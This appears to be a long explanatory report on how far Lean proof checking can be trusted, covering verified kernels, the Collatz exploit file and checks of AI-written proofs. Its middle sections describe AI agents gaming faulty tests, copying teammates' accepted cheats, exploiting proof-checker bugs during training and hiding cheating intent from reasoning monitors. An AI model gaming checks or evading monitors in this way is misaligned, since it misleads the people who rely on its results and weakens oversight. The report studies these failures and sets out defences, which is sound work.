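Equiconsistency with ZFC does not make a theory's theorems true. If ZFC is consistent, so is the theory that adds the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", even though that axiom is then false. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* gives a stronger guarantee for a large part of mathematics. It shows that Lean's theory and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which is about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The paper's example is the twin prime conjecture. The Collatz conjecture is also a statement of this kind, so a disproof that really followed Lean's rules would give a disproof in that set theory. The result does not cover statements about all functions from the real numbers to the real numbers.

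Accepting only proofs that don't use Lean's axiom of choice reduces what a reader must assume by less than one might expect. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, shows that even without any of Lean's three standard axioms, Lean's theory proves that ZF (set theory without choice) is consistent if we assume that every statement is either true or false. A contradiction in ZF would therefore produce one in this reduced version of Lean too.

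The main weakness of these results is that Lean has changed since 2019. *Lean4Lean* explains that most of the features added to the kernel in Lean 4 are just abbreviations. But nested inductive types, and a rule that makes a structure equal to one rebuilt from its fields, change the theory enough that the earlier consistency proof no longer applies directly. Breitner, who knows the code well, thinks people have exaggerated the danger of nested types. He has always found the underlying theory plausible and expected mistakes in the bookkeeping, which is where the Collatz bug was. His judgement is reasonable, but it isn't a proof.

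### What it means to verify a checker

A correctness proof for a checker establishes something like this:

> For every file, if the checker accepts the file, then everything the file proves is true in some mathematical model.

The words "every file" make this different from a test suite, which can only cover files that someone has thought of. An attacker who tries ten thousand bad proofs, or ten billion, gets no closer to success if no bad proof can pass. But the guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

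- **The background theory is consistent.** Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the proof has to assume something beyond the logic it is about.
- **The computer runs the program in the proof.** A bug in the compiler, the runtime or the hardware could make the program behave differently.
- **The correctness proof is itself valid.** Another proof assistant, or the same one, has to check it.
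- **The formal definitions are right.** People need to read what "accepts" and "model" mean in the theorem, because a badly chosen definition could make it nearly empty.

HOL Light users can already avoid relying on the compiler. Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar helped create, uses CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler has been proved correct. Kumar, Abrahamsson and their colleagues proved in HOL4 that every theorem exported by Candle's machine code is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. CakeML has no function like `Obj.magic`, so proof scripts can't use one to forge theorems. Users still depend on the processor, the operating system, HOL4's check of the proof, and a set theory strong enough to model that logic.

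Paulson calls Candle, a formally verified implementation of HOL Light, "the ultimate" choice for soundness. HOL Light's small kernel and simpler logic made Candle easier to verify. But Candle can't read Lean proofs, so Lean needed its own verified checker.

### The verification of lean4lean

Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to prove that a checker written in Lean follows Lean's rules and that those rules are consistent. The first step is to write the rules down precisely. The rule for applying a function is, in simplified form:

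```
if    f : (x : A) → B    and    a : A
then  f a : B, with a in place of x
```

The next step is to prove that whenever the checker gives a term a type, the rules allow it. In July, Lean's kernel skipped the check that `a : A` for phantom arguments. Anyone trying to prove such code correct would get stuck, because the proof would require `a` to have type `A` and nothing in the code would establish it. De Moura therefore expected that completing the verification would have exposed the Collatz bug. *Lean4Lean* reports that earlier verification work had already found one soundness bug in Lean's kernel.

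But the verification was incomplete for inductive types, the area that contained the bug. *Lean4Lean* defines the basic rules, proves some of their properties and verifies a few representative functions of the checker. For inductive types, the rules allow a file to add new equations that describe how to compute with the type. Carneiro had not yet worked out which equations a valid type may add and described this as the largest remaining gap in the theory. On August 1, 2026, the consistency proof still didn't cover inductive types, and the code that Carneiro planned to verify had inherited the Collatz bug.

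In October, de Moura expected the work to be complete within a few months. On December 3, Breitner mentioned rumours that the theoretical part was done, but only by AI and not yet published. A finished proof would be especially useful because lean4lean follows the official C++ kernel so closely that the proof would also show the official kernel's method is sound. The C++ code could still contain mistakes of its own.

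### From justifying each step to verifying the whole checker

With lean4lean unfinished and new bugs appearing, Breitner looked for an approach that would take less time. He thought the theory needed for a verified checker was missing, so he first tried a "verifying" one. A verifying checker uses a simpler logic to justify each step it takes on a particular file, but it has no general proof of correctness.

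On July 30, two days after Gopinathan's report, Breitner described the idea to Anthropic's model Claude. It was to modify nanoda and add a small LCF-style kernel for set theory. Write [e] for the set that represents a Lean expression e. The checker would then have to support its work with two kinds of theorem:

- If it computes that e reduces to e′, it proves [e] = [e′].
- If it finds that e has type t, it proves [e] ∈ [t].

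A mistake like the one in the Collatz file would then lead to a failed proof in set theory.

After a few weeks, the program could check a sizeable part of mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Building and storing all the set-theoretic statements took a lot of work, and the checker also had to repeat checks that an ordinary kernel can skip. For example, applying the function "x ↦ x + 1" to a value a and replacing the result with a + 1 is justified in set theory only if a is in the function's domain. Knowing that the result belongs to some set isn't enough to establish this. An ordinary type checker can rely on the rules of its type system, but Breitner had no proof that those rules were sound, so the program had to work out the types again. He called this extra work the "certification tax" and eventually abandoned the approach.

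To justify nested types, the program had to construct them from simpler ones and prove that the usual rules for computing with them hold. Breitner kept this part and turned it into a separate tool, lean-inductive-models, which he announced on August 17. It can construct any inductive type that Lean allows from five basic ingredients: equality, quotients, a type with one member, pairs and the natural numbers.

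Paulson asked whether type theory could derive its data types, and the tool shows that it can, starting from very little. But the rules for computing with the constructed types are theorems, whereas Lean's kernel applies such rules automatically. A version of Lean that relied only on these constructions would therefore lose some of the convenience of having the kernel compute.

### What con-leche guarantees

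Breitner's next checker, con-leche, does have a general correctness proof. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, and de Moura says Breitner supervised it heavily. Con-leche shipped with Lean 4.35.0, which the Lean Language Reference dates to October 12. That was less than eleven weeks after Breitner first described the earlier checker to Claude.

The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is all the definitions, theorems and axioms in a file. The model follows the one Carneiro developed for Lean. Since `False` becomes the empty set in this model, no accepted environment can contain a proof of it. This rules out the Collatz exploit and any other that depends on a programming mistake in the checker's method. The theorem also deals with the worry that Lean's rules for nested types might be inconsistent, at least for the types con-leche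 accepts.

Con-leche could still reject a valid proof, because the theorem does not guarantee that it accepts all of them. A model also does not show that a formal statement matches the informal theorem its author intended.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) relied on con-leche to check an AI-written proof in November. It reports that con-leche comes with a formal proof that the checker "cannot accept a false proof", relative to set theory. De Moura is more careful and calls con-leche "not bulletproof". The formal proof covers the checker's source code, but nobody has verified the Lean compiler and runtime needed to run it. The reference-counting bug found in August shows that the runtime is a realistic target.

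Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing a second checker called con-ron. Breitner proved that con-ron follows con-leche's checking method using Aeneas, a tool for proving facts about Rust code in Lean. The two checkers deliberately share a method. This would be a weakness in ordinary checkers, but here a proof covers the method, and the second checker is meant to catch compiler and runtime errors. A false proof could still pass both checkers if the same fault affected the compilers or runtimes of Lean and Rust, but de Moura considers this very unlikely.

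Con-leche's guarantee is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked its correctness proof. If that proof accidentally or deliberately exploited a bug in the kernel, the guarantee would be worthless. Other kernels can check the proof too, which makes this less likely but doesn't remove the dependence on Lean's logic. To remove that dependence, Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalising Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, and using it to verify a Lean kernel there. They describe this as a substantial project and are unsure whether translating large proofs this way would be practical.

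The con-leche checker is both verified and fast. It checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Its correctness proof covers all files at once and adds nothing to the running time, whereas the earlier checker had to justify its steps again for every file.

The size of Lean projects is a bigger obstacle. De Moura mentions one with more than 50 million lines, about 20 times as many as mathlib, and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. He says the current way of using external checkers won't scale that far. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

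For projects of ordinary size, `lake check --paranoid` runs con-leche and con-ron together with nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel. It also runs a version of the official kernel with extra memory protection, which stops when it detects corrupted memory. This combination is sensible for an untrusted proof because the verified checkers guard against mistakes in the checking method, and the others provide some protection if the verified checkers' proof of correctness or the software beneath it has a flaw.

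### The Kernel Logic Renovation

Lean's developers are working to simplify the logic itself, an effort they call the Kernel Logic Renovation. De Moura reports that Adjedj, who found the case that the first Collatz fix missed, had submitted several of the planned changes by October and was also working on simpler kernels, whose specifications would be easier for people to validate.

This moves Lean some way towards Paulson's position, but the developers are keeping proof terms and type theory rather than adopting a kernel like HOL Light's. They are trying to reduce the number of special cases that every checker has to handle. Simpler rules would help even users who already run con-leche, since people still have to judge whether its formal definitions describe the Lean they use.

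*Lean4Lean* recommended against changing the logic's rules because doing so would be very disruptive for existing users. Even a simplification can also introduce a new bug, but the verified checker, con-leche, now provides a test for each change. As Adjedj alters the official kernel, Breitner makes the same change in con-leche and repairs its correctness proof. If a new rule allowed a contradiction, the proof could not be repaired, assuming the set theory behind it is consistent.

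## Do AI provers exploit their proof checkers?

Verified checkers are most useful when a proof's author is trying to exploit the checker. AI systems can find exploits when asked, as the summer's bug reports showed, but there is much less evidence that they do so unasked. In December 2026, Breitner called the concern theoretical because he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. But training can reward models for exploiting a checker, and experiments on programming tasks show that some models cheat readily when a faulty test makes it easy.

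### How training can reward an exploit

A simple training setup for theorem proving gives an attempt one point if the checker accepts it and none otherwise. If the checker accepts every valid proof, the model's average score on a problem is

average score = P(valid proof) + P(invalid proof that the checker accepts).

Training can raise the average by increasing either probability.

Exploits hardly matter on an easy theorem, because most of the accepted attempts will be real proofs. They matter more as theorems get harder. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a hard theorem and a 1 in 1,000 chance of stumbling on an exploit. Ten out of every eleven points the model earns would then come from the exploit.

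Some training methods also amplify rare successes. In one common method, the model makes a batch of attempts at the same problem, and the method weights each attempt by how many standard deviations its score is from the batch average. If 32 of 64 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1. If only one succeeds, its weight is about 7.9. This is sensible when the rare success is a clever proof, but it boosts a rare exploit just as much.

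False statements in the training set make this worse. A false statement has no valid proof, so an exploit is the only way to score. A proof of False also works on every other problem in the set, whereas a technique for proving inequalities helps with only some.

The main obstacle for the model is finding an exploit. The Collatz file needed a malformed definition, a way to send it straight to the kernel, and padding that made two hashes match. An attempt with only two of these would have scored zero, the same as an attempt with none, so a model is unlikely to find this exploit by trial and error alone.

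Exploiting a known bug is much easier for a model than finding a new one. The post-mortem and the test files for the summer's kernel bugs are public, so later models may be trained on them. If a laboratory still scores proofs with an old version of Lean, such a model could exploit a bug that newer versions have fixed.

### Was the Collatz file an example?

Whether this was reward hacking depends on what Kumar asked the model to do. It was if the task was to settle the conjecture and the model attacked the checker instead. If the task was to get a false theorem past Lean, the model was following instructions. De Moura writes only that Kumar produced the disproof "with AI assistance", which fits both cases.

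Most of the other evidence suggests that Kumar knew what the file was. The Lean FRO credits Kumar with discovering the bug and writes that Kumar "demonstrated" how to combine it with the one in nanoda. Max also writes that Kumar found the bug and used it in the launch of a company.

Kumar also had the background to recognise a cheat and a commercial reason to publicise one. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that Kumar worked on safety at Google DeepMind and studied how AI finds shortcuts that satisfy the letter of a rule but miss its point. Kumar is now chief technology officer of Sequent, a London startup whose AI searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. A separate checker with no AI in it then accepts or rejects each proof. Dina says this checker is HOL4, while Max says it is Candle. Neither uses Lean's kernel, so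 a public failure of that kernel is good advertising for Sequent.

The way the file got past nanoda also suggests planning. According to de Moura, the proof "was built so that" the old nanoda would accept the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Passing Lean's check alone did not require this, so either someone made passing both checkers a goal, or the model prepared for a second check.

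The model probably contributed the part of the exploit that uses the nanoda bug. Kumar can't rule out that the model had seen the report of that bug, and this doubt wouldn't arise if Kumar had chosen the bug personally. The model could still have been following an instruction to fool both programs.

Most likely, then, Kumar knowingly used AI to build or refine an exploit. But the model may have first cheated on an ordinary proof task, and Kumar may have noticed and turned the result into a joke. The original prompts and the record of the model's work would show which happened. Without them, the file is good evidence that AI can help defeat two checkers at once, but not that an AI decided to deceive its users.

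### How much Breitner's observation tells us

Breitner mentions "publicity stunts" in which someone made it look as if an agent had been sneaky. The description fits the Collatz file, although he doesn't name it. He works at the Lean FRO and follows kernel bugs closely, so he would probably have heard of a public case in which an agent exploited Lean without being asked. His observation is decent evidence that such cases were rare or absent among the proofs people had examined in public.

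It is much weaker evidence about training inside AI companies, where models make the most attempts and the incentive to cheat is strongest. Max doubts whether OpenAI found all the kernel bugs it reported by deliberately looking for them. A model might have submitted a strange proof during training that staff then traced to a bug, and the Lean developers would have received the same bug report.

Some published proofs could also contain unnoticed exploits. Xena recommends several tests for AI-generated Lean code and notes that in many cases, including OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, nobody has yet run them systematically. But it also rejects the view that we learn little from Lean checking because AI systems will reward hack.

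### Flaws in the kernel, the tools and the task

Breitner was writing about bugs in Lean, but a model can also get undeserved credit when Lean works correctly, because the problem may be wrong.

| Location of the flaw | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The unchecked argument in the Collatz file | A corrected or verified kernel |
| Surrounding tools | The string function that Trail of Bits used for its fake Fermat proof | An axiom audit, or a check of the exported proof |
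| Task | A theorem with a missing condition | Someone who reads the statement carefully |

The Collatz conjecture gives a simple example of a flawed task. A correct formal statement has to exclude zero, because Lean's natural numbers start there. Suppose that a problem-setter forgets to do this and asks for a proof of

```
theorem collatz_fails :
    ¬ ∀ n : Nat, ∃ k, collatzStep^[k] n = 1
```

Zero is even, and half of zero is zero, so the sequence from zero never reaches 1. The theorem is true and has a very short proof, which every correct checker should accept. Comparator would accept it too, since the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge file. A model that submits this proof gets full credit for a result that doesn't help settle the Collatz conjecture.

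An error in the formal statement is much easier to exploit than a kernel bug, because the model needs only ordinary Lean and may exploit the error without detecting it. An honest mathematician would notice how easy the problem had become and report the mistake, but a training system that scores only accepted proofs doesn't reward the model for doing so.

An AI has more opportunities to exploit a proof checker when it translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this task. In the easier one, the theorem's statement has already been translated correctly, and the AI translates only the proof. Developers count the translation as a success if it compiles with no `sorry` and no extra axioms. But the AI can meet that standard by changing the argument. The Lean proof would still establish the theorem,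 but it would not reveal a mistake in the original proof.

In the harder version, the AI also translates the definitions and theorems, so it could replace a difficult claim with one it can prove. Bastounis and colleagues collect examples in which AI translations failed to match the original mathematics. These examples show that an AI could make such a swap, but not that any did so on purpose. Mathematics is hard to translate, and a model can change the meaning of a statement by mistake.

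### Vaid's experiments on cheating

The best experimental evidence on how models behave when they can cheat comes from programming. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents from writing code specifically to pass that test. An agent could comply by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem.

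Among agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% broke the rule when working alone. In teams, 33% broke it in the first round, before they had seen their teammates' code. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Adding that sentence to the instructions for single agents led 30 of 68 to cheat, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated after Vaid removed it.

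An example from a teammate had an even larger effect. After seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% among gpt-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% among gpt-5.6-terra agents.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's models are always more honest. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

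Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. Warnings from honest teammates worked better in some conditions. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one, and 2 when there were two. A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents still copying it.

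Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, which suggests that most of the effect came from what was still in the conversation. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

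Vaid offers two explanations for the spread. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, and they may learn how to cheat from the example. The label matters, because agents copied identical cheats much more often when the record marked them as accepted. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, so learning the method probably matters too.

This problem could be more serious for a team of agents writing a large Lean proof, because they would share lemmas that Lean had accepted. If one of those lemmas proved False, the other agents could cite it to prove anything, without learning the exploit or copying any code. The damage would at least be easy to undo afterwards, since a corrected kernel would reject that lemma and everything that depended on it.

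These results don't show how often models would exploit Lean. Agents in the experiments could pass the faulty test only by cheating, but a model trying to prove a true theorem may be able to find a valid proof. The cheat was also easy to write, while a kernel exploit takes expert knowledge. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore apply better to badly stated theorems, which any capable model can exploit, than to kernel bugs like the Collatz one.

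There is some evidence of similar spreading outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which agents seem to have picked up undesired behaviour from a shared message board, though how strongly it spread is unclear.

### A $256 bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026, Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof would soon fool experienced Lean users. The bet runs for one year. Max wins if all of the following happen:

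- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- People discuss it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, for example because it claims an important result. At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it.
- Despite this attention, it takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed. The flaw can be a subtle mistake in the statement or a bug or vulnerability in Lean, broadly understood.

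Max has bet that within a year a false proof will survive the kind of review that exposed Kumar's file, which appeared too early to count. The loser donates to the winner's chosen charity.

Max argues that companies are under financial pressure to use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score, and that models trained this way consistently learn to cheat. Max also draws on experience in computer security, where attackers have even exploited the physics of memory chips to change stored data. A harmless-looking Lean tactic might similarly corrupt memory so that the kernel accepts a false proof. Max doubts that reviewers will catch everything, because programmers can write code that is very hard to understand.

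Thomas, who took the other side of the bet, also expects more soundness bugs and expects some models to cheat. The two sides disagree about how long the cheat would stay hidden once Lean experts became suspicious.

According to Thomas, an exploit is brittle because it has to look normal however an expert inspects it. The bad definition in the Collatz file passed the kernel, but it failed Thomas's test of writing it back out as source code and produced an error when inspected in Lean's interactive display.

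Investigators can also search the original files for the unusual commands a metaprogram needs to bypass normal checks. An author can move those commands somewhere less obvious, but Thomas thinks making them look harmless is very hard. Lean has a limited number of places where a metaprogram can bypass the checks, so even a much more capable model can't keep inventing new ones.

This is a strong argument when the suspicious file is small. The source-code test is less reliable in a large project because Lean's printed output sometimes omits details that Lean needs to read it back in, so some valid definitions will also fail. If this happened to 1% of the theorems in a library the size of mathlib, investigators would have about 3,000 false alarms to examine. The test would also miss any bad definition that the elaborator wrongly accepts.

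Thomas recognises that size is a problem and considers a small exploit in a huge project completely different from one in a small file. Thomas also admits to having said little about mistakes in the trusted statement. This gap is significant because Max can win with a subtly wrong theorem, without any bug in Lean. The methods that expose malformed definitions won't help if a definition is well formed but has the wrong meaning.

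A win for Max would not necessarily signal serious misalignment, though both bettors say it would. The terms don't require the AI to have cheated on its own initiative. Max would also win if a person asked a model to produce a convincing fake proof, or if a model made a mistake that took experts three days to find. The bet is a better test of how well people can review AI-written proofs than of whether the models are misaligned.

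### What laboratories can do

Even if Thomas wins, laboratories that train on Lean will still have a problem. Experts may be able to expose a false proof within 48 hours, but nobody can check millions of training attempts that closely, so the automatic checks have to stop most exploits before they earn any reward.

A model that learns to exploit a proof checker may also become misaligned outside mathematics. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained models on coding tasks. Models that discovered ways to cheat on those tasks then showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated situations. This result doesn't establish that exploiting a proof checker would have the same effect. Max and Thomas worry that a model trained to get past both Lean and its monitors would become very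 good at fooling people.

The obvious first defence is to use current and verified checkers. A laboratory can run one fast checker on every attempt and the others only on the proofs that the first one accepts, which adds little computation when most attempts fail.

Keeping one good checker out of the scoring would also help. If the model earns points for passing a checker, training can teach it to exploit that checker's weaknesses. Staff can use the separate checker to estimate how often this happens. When it rejects a proof that earned full marks, they should find out which checker is wrong.

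Laboratories can also add a few statements that people have already disproved. No valid proof of these statements should exist, so if the checker accepts one, there is almost certainly a flaw in the checker or the tools around it. The model should get no reward for such a proof, because a reward would teach the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful, but training against the monitor is risky. Vaid recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers made a reasoning monitor part of the reward. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing in their reasoning that they intended to. A better proof checker doesn't have quite the same drawback, because it rejects an invalid proof whatever the model writes about it, but it still needs protection from models that learn to exploit it.

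None of these checks will find a theorem with the wrong meaning. Laboratories need people to review samples of the problems for such errors, especially problems that suddenly become easy. They should also reward models for correctly reporting a faulty problem. Otherwise, a model that detects the missing condition in a Collatz problem earns marks only by exploiting the omission.

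## When a checked proof of a surprising result deserves doubt

The Collatz file contained a purported proof that some number never reaches 1, but it didn't identify the number. A reader could find that suspicious without knowing anything about Lean's kernel. How much we trust a checker's result should depend partly on what the theorem states and whether anyone can test it outside Lean.

### A counterexample with no number

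A constructive proof that something exists gives an example or a method for finding one. A non-constructive proof shows only that one must exist. For example, at least two people in a room of 367 must share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible dates. The argument is valid, but we can't use it to identify them.

A Collatz counterexample could be a starting number that leads into a new cycle. Applying the same rules to negative numbers shows what a cycle looks like:

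−5 → −14 → −7 → −20 → −10 → −5.

Anyone can check this by hand. A new cycle of positive numbers would have to be far longer. Each odd number n in it gets multiplied by 3 + 1/n, each even number gets halved, and the sequence must end up where it began. If the cycle has m even numbers and k odd ones, n₁ to nₖ, then

2^m = (3 + 1/n₁) × (3 + 1/n₂) × … × (3 + 1/nₖ).

Barina's search up to 2^71 found no exceptions, so every number n in a new cycle is larger than that, and every 1/n is tiny. The ratio of 2^m to 3^k must then be extremely close to 1, so the cycle must have hundreds of billions of steps. A computer could still confirm such a cycle with ordinary arithmetic and no proof assistant.

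The other possibility is a sequence that climbs forever without repeating. No finite calculation can confirm this, because the sequence might still fall to 1 after a trillion steps. Someone would have to prove that it never does, and readers would have to check that proof even if it gave the starting number.

A disproof of Collatz could be correct without giving a counterexample, and mathematicians have accepted disproofs like this before. The Mertens conjecture concerns a running total over the whole numbers from 1 to n. A number adds 1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, subtracts 1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and adds nothing if a prime repeats. The conjecture was that, beyond the first number, the total stays between −√n and √n. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that it eventually goes outside those limits, without giving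 an n where it does.

A fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture is easier to expose if it names a counterexample. If Kumar's file had used its proof of False to show that 27 never reaches 1, anyone could have run the sequence from 27 and seen it reach 1 after 111 steps. A much larger number would have taken longer to test, but the result would probably have been the same. Because the file named no number, readers could test only the proof. That justifies a much closer look at the proof, though it doesn't refute it.

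### How much an accepted proof should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how far to trust an accepted proof of a surprising statement. It says that

odds after acceptance = odds before × P(accepted proof, if the statement is true) / P(accepted proof, if it is false).

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that an AI system tries to prove a statement in Lean. If the statement is true, the system gets a proof accepted 10% of the time. If the statement is false, it succeeds 1 time in 10,000 because of a flaw in the checker. Acceptance is 1,000 times likelier for a true statement than for a false one, so it multiplies the odds by 1,000:

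| Statement | Chance it is true, before | Chance it is true, after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A lemma that experts expect to hold | 95% | 99.995% |
| An open question that could go either way | 50% | 99.9% |
| A claim that experts would find shocking | 0.01% | 9% |

After this verdict, the lemma is almost certainly true, but the shocking claim is still probably false. Suppose a second checker accepts every valid proof and only 1 in 1,000 of the invalid ones that got past the first. If it accepts the shocking proof too, the chance that the claim is true rises to 99%. More checking can make a claim credible even if it started out very unlikely, provided the checkers don't share weaknesses.

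Acceptance can also provide no evidence that a statement is true. In late July, someone with Kumar's exploit and the affected versions of Lean and nanoda could get both programs to accept any statement, true or false. The two probabilities in the formula would then be equal, so acceptance wouldn't change the odds.

The numerical search and a rough calculation both support putting "Collatz is false" near the bottom of the table. The calculation suggests that the sequences tend to shrink. An odd number gets multiplied by about 3 and then halved until it is odd again. On average that takes two halvings, so the typical change from one odd number to the next is a factor of about 3/4. Neither the search nor the calculation rules out a counterexample. Some sequence might avoid the average behaviour forever, and the Mertens conjecture was disproved even though it held for every number that anyone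 had checked.

### A disproof that readers could check themselves

The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, six days before the Collatz file, was also surprising, but it came with an explicit counterexample. The conjecture is about maps that take a list of complex numbers to another list of the same length using polynomials. For example:

F(x, y) = (x + y², y).

The map's Jacobian determinant, which we calculate from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Here it is 1 everywhere. We can also undo F with the polynomial map that takes (u, v) to (u − v², v). The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

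Someone who receives a supposed counterexample can expand the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then check that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. An ordinary algebra program can do both calculations.

It therefore hardly mattered that Alpöge had found the counterexample with an AI model, or whether Lean's kernel had a bug at the time. A false counterexample has almost no chance of passing the test, so by Bayes' rule even a very sceptical reader should accept a counterexample that passes.

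### Buzzard's four questions

Most theorems don't come with an object that readers can test. Writing on Xena in November, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about a Lean repository, particularly an AI-generated one, before believing what its authors claim:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

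The Collatz file failed on the fourth question. Buzzard's examples show problems that can arise on the earlier ones. One is a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It doesn't exclude zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles because Lean lets people write false statements, but it has no valid proof.

Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code among the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, and about 38 of them have this problem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" in the announcement could easily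 assume that Lean had checked the paper's main theorem.

Volunteers have done some of the other checks. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of OpenAI's Lean proofs and finding them internally consistent, while admitting to not understanding any of them. This work is useful, but answering the first question requires someone to compare the code with the paper.

The comparison can be hard even for experts. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its final statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement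 is right. The proof is good evidence against a mistake that made the statement false, since a false statement should have no proof, but it is weaker evidence against a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

Compiling a small project is simple, but Buzzard had to borrow a machine to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He had told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. If readers believed only what they had compiled themselves, most of them couldn't judge a proof of this size.

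### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. It states that every zero of the function, apart from some trivial cases, lies on one line in the complex plane. A disproof could have given a zero off the line as a counterexample, but a proof that there are no exceptions has no comparable example to check.

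Alpöge also released only the Lean code, without a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, but they were surprised that someone had proved it. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that five weeks earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had said AI couldn't make progress on the problem and had predicted further progress around 2050. Maier points out that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. But OpenAI had already proved a weaker version, the generalized quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes as part of the October release. That made a full proof less surprising than it would have been a year before.

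The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four of Buzzard's questions within a day and declared full confidence in the proof:

| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Comparator and con-leche each confirmed that the theorem matches mathlib's statement |
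| Does it rely on a kernel bug? | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file on a second run. Nanoda then checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

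The evidence for the Riemann proof is much stronger than the evidence for the Collatz file, which had passed one unverified kernel and an outdated version of another. Con-leche's acceptance matters most because con-leche is a verified checker. Claude wrote both con-leche and the Riemann proof, so the agreement of checkers written by people also helps.

The formal statement was unusually easy to trust because mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude had no opportunity to change its meaning. The classification theorem, by contrast, needed thousands of lines of new definitions. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions critics who found vacuous definitions, ones with no useful content, in the middle of the code. Such definitions could make the argument harder to follow, but they don't threaten the theorem, because mathlib's statement doesn't use them and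 the checkers verified every step that leads to it.

### What human proofs have added

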